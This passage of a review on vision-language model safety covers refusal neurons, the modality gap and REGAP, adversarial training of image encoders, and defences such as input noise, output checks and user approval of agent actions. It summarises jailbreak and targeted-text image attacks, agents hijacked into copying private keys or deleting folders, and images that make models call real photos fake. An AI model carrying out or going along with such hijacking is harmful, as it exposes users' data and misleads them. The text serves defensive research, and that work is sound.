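Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request, not the image. They used text to identify the neurons that drive refusal in each of ten models, an average of 88 per model. Replacing these neurons' activations with their average values for safe requests reduced refusals of similar requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. Doing the same to neurons identified from harmful images had no consistent effect.

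Harmful pictures also triggered few refusals when the accompanying question was harmless, with nine of the ten models refusing less than 26% of the time. Most models refused more often when the picture contained harmful writing, probably because reading the words activated the refusal they had learned from text.

Zhang and colleagues' results are mostly compatible with those of Li and colleagues, although Zhang and colleagues call Li and colleagues' conclusion incorrect. Li and colleagues provide good evidence that a picture's content has little influence on refusal, while Zhang and colleagues show that the presence of any picture can matter a great deal. The earlier data also contain signs of this, since Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful requests without an image and 95.6% with a blank one. Many of the other models already refused over 90% of these requests without an image, which left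 little room to detect an increase.

### The modality gap and REGAP

In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) link unsafe behaviour to the modality gap, the distance between image and text vectors. They measured the gap by comparing the distributions of image and text vectors at every layer. They also measured each model's unsafe rate, the share of its answers to harmful prompts that a judge model classified as harmful.

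Models with a larger gap tended to give more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 when Yang and colleagues measured the gap in the finished models and 0.78 when they measured it after pretraining, the stage in which developers train the projector on images and captions. This evidence is weak because the paper reports results for only five models, which also differ in their training data and design. With so few models, correlations at least this strong would occur by chance about 12% to 18% of the time.

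REGAP, the training method in the same paper, provides interventional evidence. It adds a penalty to the usual captioning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{caption}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|v_a - t_b\|^2$$

Here $v_a$ is one of $m$ image vectors, $t_b$ is one of $n$ text vectors, and α keeps the penalty from overwhelming the captioning loss. Before this change, the distance between image and text vectors was more than 30 times the distance between text vectors. REGAP changes only the projector's training and needs no examples of harmful requests.

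The table gives unsafe rates for a LLaVA-1.5 model. The last column gives the rates when Yang and colleagues combined REGAP with SimCLIP, an image encoder trained to resist altered pixels.

| Test | Text-only model | LLaVA | With REGAP | With REGAP and SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with related photographs | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% | 38.5% |
| Harmful requests with adversarial images | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% | 29.1% |
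| FigStep, with instructions written in images | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 44.0% |
| Average of seven tests | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% | 33.5% |

REGAP also lowered the average unsafe rate from 39.5% to 30.6% on ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% on MiniGPT-4. Scores on ten tests of general ability fell by about half a point on average for LLaVA. (The paper's printed averages imply a drop of 1.1 points, but they don't match the individual scores.)

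These experiments show that the training change improves safety, but they don't prove that distance is the cause, because the penalty may alter other properties of the image vectors. The gap also can't fully explain refusal, since images made ten of Zhang and colleagues' settings stricter. REGAP hardly helped on FigStep. Even the best combination had an average unsafe rate of 33.5%, although the paper's introduction describes its safety as on par with text-only models.

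*Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to strengthen the warning signal without retraining. The method finds the few image vectors closest to the embeddings of words such as "violence" and moves them further in that direction. The reported attack success rates deserve little weight because, for DeepSeek-VL, the rate with the defence is 15.3% of the undefended rate in every category and for every type of image. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce the same ratio each time.

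### Training an encoder on altered images

Adversarial training tries to make the encoder and the model respond less to hostile pixels. Its objective combines a minimum and a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\right]$$

The inner part simulates an attack on each training image $x$ with correct output $y$, using a few steps of PGD to search for the change δ that raises the loss most within the budget. The outer part then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered images. For an encoder such as CLIP, the loss measures how badly the encoder matches images to captions, while for a complete vision-language model it measures how improbable the correct answer is.

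Earlier methods such as FARE briefly fine-tune an existing CLIP encoder while keeping its vectors close to the originals, so developers can swap it into a finished model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained an encoder on altered images from the start and connected it to LLaVA. They then trained some versions of the whole model on altered images as well. The table shows accuracy on VQA v2:

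| Model | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| New encoder only | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| New encoder, whole model trained at 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| New encoder, whole model trained at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

The best protection at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by about five points compared with using the new encoder alone. Adversarial training also often adds 5 to 10 times as much computation, because each update requires a search for δ. Training the encoder took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, and the final stage for the last model in the table took another day and a half on 32 graphics processors. Some of the improvement over FARE may come from the new encoder being larger and accepting higher-resolution images.

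Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison in June 2026. They used an encoder of the same size as ordinary CLIP and retrained FARE at the same image resolution. The stronger attack in the last column tries several correct answers as targets for the search to avoid, then attacks the hardest images again at higher numerical precision. Each figure is an average over four sets of questions:

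| Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Robust encoder | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| Robust encoder, adversarial instruction tuning | 49.4% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The extra training in the last row lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and helped mainly against the stronger attack. In both studies, training the whole model on altered images failed when its encoder was ordinary CLIP. In the 2026 study, this training lowered clean accuracy from 54.6% to 36.6%, and the model still got almost no answers right under the stronger attack. This is probably because altered images moved the fragile encoder's vectors so far that the language model could learn little from them.

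A robust encoder can't protect a model that also uses a fragile one. When Malik and colleagues combined a robust encoder with ordinary CLIP, the model's accuracy on three sets of questions under attack at 4/255 was 17.9%, compared with 41.3% with the robust encoder alone and 18.5% with CLIP alone.

The robust encoder in the table also handled some kinds of image degradation worse than ordinary CLIP, which clean accuracy doesn't measure. When the researchers increased the contrast reduction from the mildest level to the most severe, the captioning score fell by 95% with the robust encoder and 31% with CLIP. With fog, the drops were 61% and 14%. The robust encoder did better with JPEG compression, but a system used outdoors might lose more performance to bad weather than it gains against attackers.

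### Larger budgets and adapted attacks

The training objective rewards correct answers only for image changes within the budget ε, so it doesn't train the model to behave well under larger changes. Doubling ε doubles the range allowed for each of the 338,688 values in a 336 × 336 pixel colour image, which makes the set of allowed images 2^338,688 times as large, ignoring limits at black and white. Training doesn't guarantee safety even within the original budget, because a three-step search can miss changes that an attacker would find in a hundred steps.

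Malik and colleagues tested this with jailbreak images at much larger budgets. The table gives the number of toxic answers to about 1,200 prompts:

| Encoder | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Robust encoder | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| Robust encoder, adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

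FARE more than halved the number at 16/255 but did worse than ordinary CLIP at 128/255. The other defended models kept most of their advantage. Protection can therefore extend beyond the training budget, but developers have to test whether it does. The number for ordinary CLIP fell between the first two budgets even though the attacker had more freedom, so these searches probably missed the most damaging images.

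In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues also tried to make models write six chosen texts, including a command to an email tool. When each pixel could change by at most 4/255, the attack always succeeded with ordinary CLIP and never with the defended models. At 16/255, it succeeded 65.0% of the time with FARE and 2 times out of 60 (3.3%) with the model trained against changes of up to 8/255.

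The defence mostly stopped the attacker from making that model write a chosen text, but it didn't stop the model from misdescribing images. Under attack, its captioning score fell from 107.8 at a perturbation limit of 4/255 to 37.0 at 16/255.

Parts of the attacker's sentence also became visible in some of the images prepared against robust models at 16/255. Software that transcribes text might find them, which could help defenders. But readable text tends to work on many models, so an attack that still works after adversarial training might transfer better.

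An attack adapted to a defence can defeat it without a larger budget. Earlier researchers had reported that warning a model about possible tampering made it more robust. Malik and colleagues found that such prompt changes gave models with ordinary CLIP only marginal gains under the stronger attack at 8/255.

### Changing the input, checking the output and limiting actions

Other defences work around the model instead of retraining it. The table compares them by the attacker's aim:

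| Defence | False perception | Chosen text | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur or compression | Can restore the correct perception | Can disrupt the hidden pattern | Can disrupt the hidden pattern |
| Replacing the image with a caption | The caption may repeat the error | Removes hidden vectors, but not words copied into the caption | Same as for chosen text |
| Output check | Usually finds nothing wrong | Stops recognisably harmful text | Stops commands that break a rule |
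| Approval before actions | Doesn't correct the answer | Doesn't correct the answer | Stops actions that the user recognises as wrong |

Input transformations can work against all three aims because they change the image before the encoder processes it. Malik and colleagues added random noise to attacked images and raised the scores of a model with ordinary CLIP from near zero to about the level of robust models. The noise moved the attacked images' vectors back towards those of the clean images, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. It reduced the model's accuracy on clean images only slightly.

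The defence still worked when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image. Malik and colleagues caution that it doesn't hold against a fully white-box attacker who adapts to it. Seip and Hein's tests showed a similar weakness in compression. These transformations also don't reliably remove readable text or a carefully edited detail.

Converting the image to a caption, as some retrieval systems do, discards details the user may need. According to Yang and colleagues, defences that clean or convert inputs are often sensitive to detection errors and slow the system down.

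A check on the output doesn't depend on how the attack entered, so it can catch a jailbreak through an image, a poisoned cache or a typed suffix. It is less useful when the attack produces false but plausible text. If an altered photograph makes the model write that the lake is closed, that sentence contains nothing for a harmful-content classifier to flag. A check on the model's commands can be stricter. For example, a system could block any message to an address that the user hasn't supplied, whatever explanation the model gives.

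Requiring a user's approval for an agent's actions makes a successful attack less damaging. If the agents in *AgentHijack* had needed approval for each terminal command, a user could have stopped them from copying private keys or deleting folders. The software has to enforce this requirement outside the model, because an attacker who controls the model's output could make the model ignore an instruction to ask first.

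Approval works less well when the attacker influences a choice between reasonable options. If an image like those of Han and colleagues or Seip and Hein sways the agent, the user still sees a suitable product and may have no reason to refuse it. People would probably also read approval requests less carefully if they were frequent, so the limits should focus on actions that are costly or hard to undo.

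### Honest answers about a false perception

Alignment training teaches a model what to do with the information it has. For example, it can teach a model to refuse harmful requests or report truthfully what it perceives in a picture. If an altered photograph makes a heron look like a stork to the model, "This is a stork" is an honest answer to a harmless question. The model has nothing to refuse, and training it to be more honest would not correct the error because it is already reporting what it perceives.

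*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* used this weakness to make models describe photographs of real events as fake. An output check that relies on the same picture may repeat the mistake, especially if it uses a similar encoder, because an image that fools one model often fools others. A robust encoder can prevent some of these errors. Otherwise the system needs evidence from outside the altered image. If the model reports a stork, for example, a visitor guide that lists herons but no storks on that lake would be evidence of a mistake, unless the attacker has poisoned the guide too.
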